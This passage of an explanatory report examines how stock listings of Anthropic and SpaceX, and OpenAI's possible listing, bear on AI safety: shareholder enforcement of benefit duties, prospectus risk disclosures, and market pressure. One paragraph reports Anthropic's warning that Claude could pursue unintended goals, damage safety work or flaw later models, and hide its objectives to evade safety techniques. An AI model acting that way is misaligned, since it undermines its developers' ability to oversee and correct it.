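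The IPO therefore made Anthropic's duty much easier to enforce. At its private valuation in May, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, so only a few very large holders could have sued. At the 3 December price, a shareholder needs about 16,500 shares to sue. At OpenAI's target valuation, 2% would be worth $25 billion, and a listing would cut the requirement to $2 million in stock.

Delaware courts generally accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict, and if a sensible person could approve the decision. Because the law mostly protects directors' freedom to choose, a shareholder who sued to force the release of a possibly dangerous model would probably lose. So would one who sued because Anthropic had released a model after weighing the risks.

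People harmed by a model cannot use this provision unless they own enough shares, though they may have other claims. California's attorney general could also try to enforce OpenAI's 2025 agreement. Musk sued as a donor to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, but his case failed because he filed it too late.

SpaceX is a Texas company and not a public benefit corporation, so its directors have no such duty to balance. It has also made it harder for shareholders to sue. Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control* lists analyses of its arbitration clause, its ban on class actions and the minimum stake it requires for some lawsuits. Texas lets companies set that minimum at up to 3% of the stock, which at SpaceX would be worth more than $50 billion. In one of the analyses, the law professor Ann Lipton argues that SpaceX has weakened all three of a shareholder's usual protections: the ability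 to vote, to sell and to sue.

Without class actions, small investors have little reason to bring a claim. Someone who bought 100 SpaceX shares in the IPO had lost about $300 by 4 December. No lawyer would take that case on its own, even if the company had misled the buyer.

### What the prospectuses disclose about AI risk

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Many of these risks are ordinary, such as competition and regulation. But Anthropic also told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern.

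Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's coding and research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that if Claude pursued goals its developers did not intend, it could damage that work or introduce flaws into later models. The company added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline" as a result.

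Anthropic also warned that it may be impossible to insure fully against an AI catastrophe. The harm might exceed what any single insurer, or perhaps the whole industry, could pay for. A large enough accident could therefore wipe out shareholders' investment and leave the company unable to compensate the people harmed.

Mowshowitz found that, despite the page count, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as routine. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

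Both descriptions can be accurate. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company, since investors who were clearly warned will find it hard to claim later that the company misled them. The section shows what Anthropic thinks could go wrong, but it does not commit Anthropic to spending anything on prevention.

Investors and law professors who read the SpaceX prospectus focused on Musk's powers, while valuation experts focused on the market it claimed for AI. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so investors cannot yet compare its account of AI risk with Anthropic's.

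One of Anthropic's safety commitments led to the government action that features most prominently in its risk factors. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a "supply-chain risk".

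Anthropic challenged that label in court. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

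This is the best evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose business over a safety commitment. Anthropic took that position while it was still private, but it kept to it while it prepared to sell shares, and the people who bought them had notice of the cost.

### The dispute over listing and safety

The argument that listing endangers safety is based on financial pressure. A listed company reports its revenue every quarter, and investors may sell if growth slows. Altman has given safety as a reason for OpenAI to delay listing. Aprill's worry about directors dazzled by profits applies to the board of any listed company, because directors can check the share price every day.

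Employees feel this more than directors do, because much of their wealth is in stock. If a delayed model caused a 10% fall from the 3 December price, the 2.85 billion shares covered by Anthropic's options and stock awards would lose about $34 billion on paper. Each founder's 240 million shares would lose about $2.9 billion, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund, so it has more money for charitable work when the share price is high.

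Anthropic's prospectus contains a more direct argument for speed. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also reports that Anthropic has proposed ways to control the pace of AI progress, but under these proposals it will not slow down on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

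However, most of these pressures existed before the IPO. Employees already owned stock, rivals were releasing models, and Anthropic had signed compute contracts that it could meet only by growing quickly. In 2022, while still private, it held back its first Claude model for further safety testing and lost ground to OpenAI, which released ChatGPT first.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made part of the opposite case when she welcomed the outside scrutiny that a listing brings. She was talking about finances, but securities law also covers important statements about safety. If a company falsely claims in its prospectus to run a safety test, people who bought in the offering can sue over their losses, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Fewer people could bring such a claim against a private company.

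The threat of a lawsuit works best against specific statements. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to support much of a case, so a company worried about liability might make fewer precise commitments. Listing could therefore make safety claims more honest but also weaker.

Listing also reduces a company's dependence on a few large backers. The public supplied about 78% of the $119.5 billion that investors paid for Anthropic shares in November. Zinner found that the deal also freed Anthropic from some conditions on its funding. Google and AMD had promised financing that Anthropic could draw only in certain circumstances, such as when AMD's chips reached agreed milestones. They replaced $12.5 billion of those promises with cash.

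The money raised in November makes a delay easier to afford. If holding back a model cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's revenue, the company would lose about $1.7 billion, which it could easily absorb. Shareholders might lose far more, since a 10% fall in the stock would erase about $160 billion of market value. But at Anthropic, they could not use their votes to punish the people who ordered the delay.

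SpaceX offers some evidence that a controlling founder can ignore the market. After its stock fell sharply in August amid worries about its AI spending, the company still planned to roughly double capital spending in the fourth quarter. If investors could not slow Musk's spending, they probably could not make him rush or delay a model either. But this evidence concerns spending, not safety, and shows only that SpaceX's safety decisions depend on Musk.

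There is no good evidence yet that listing has changed how SpaceX or Anthropic tests or releases its models. Anthropic had been public for only 17 days by 6 December. The closest sign of a change is the cautious tone Mowshowitz noticed in Anthropic's prospectus, but the company's lawyers might have insisted on that even if its engineers had changed nothing. OpenAI will be a useful comparison while it stays private. If all three companies start releasing models after less testing, competition is a more likely cause than the stock market.
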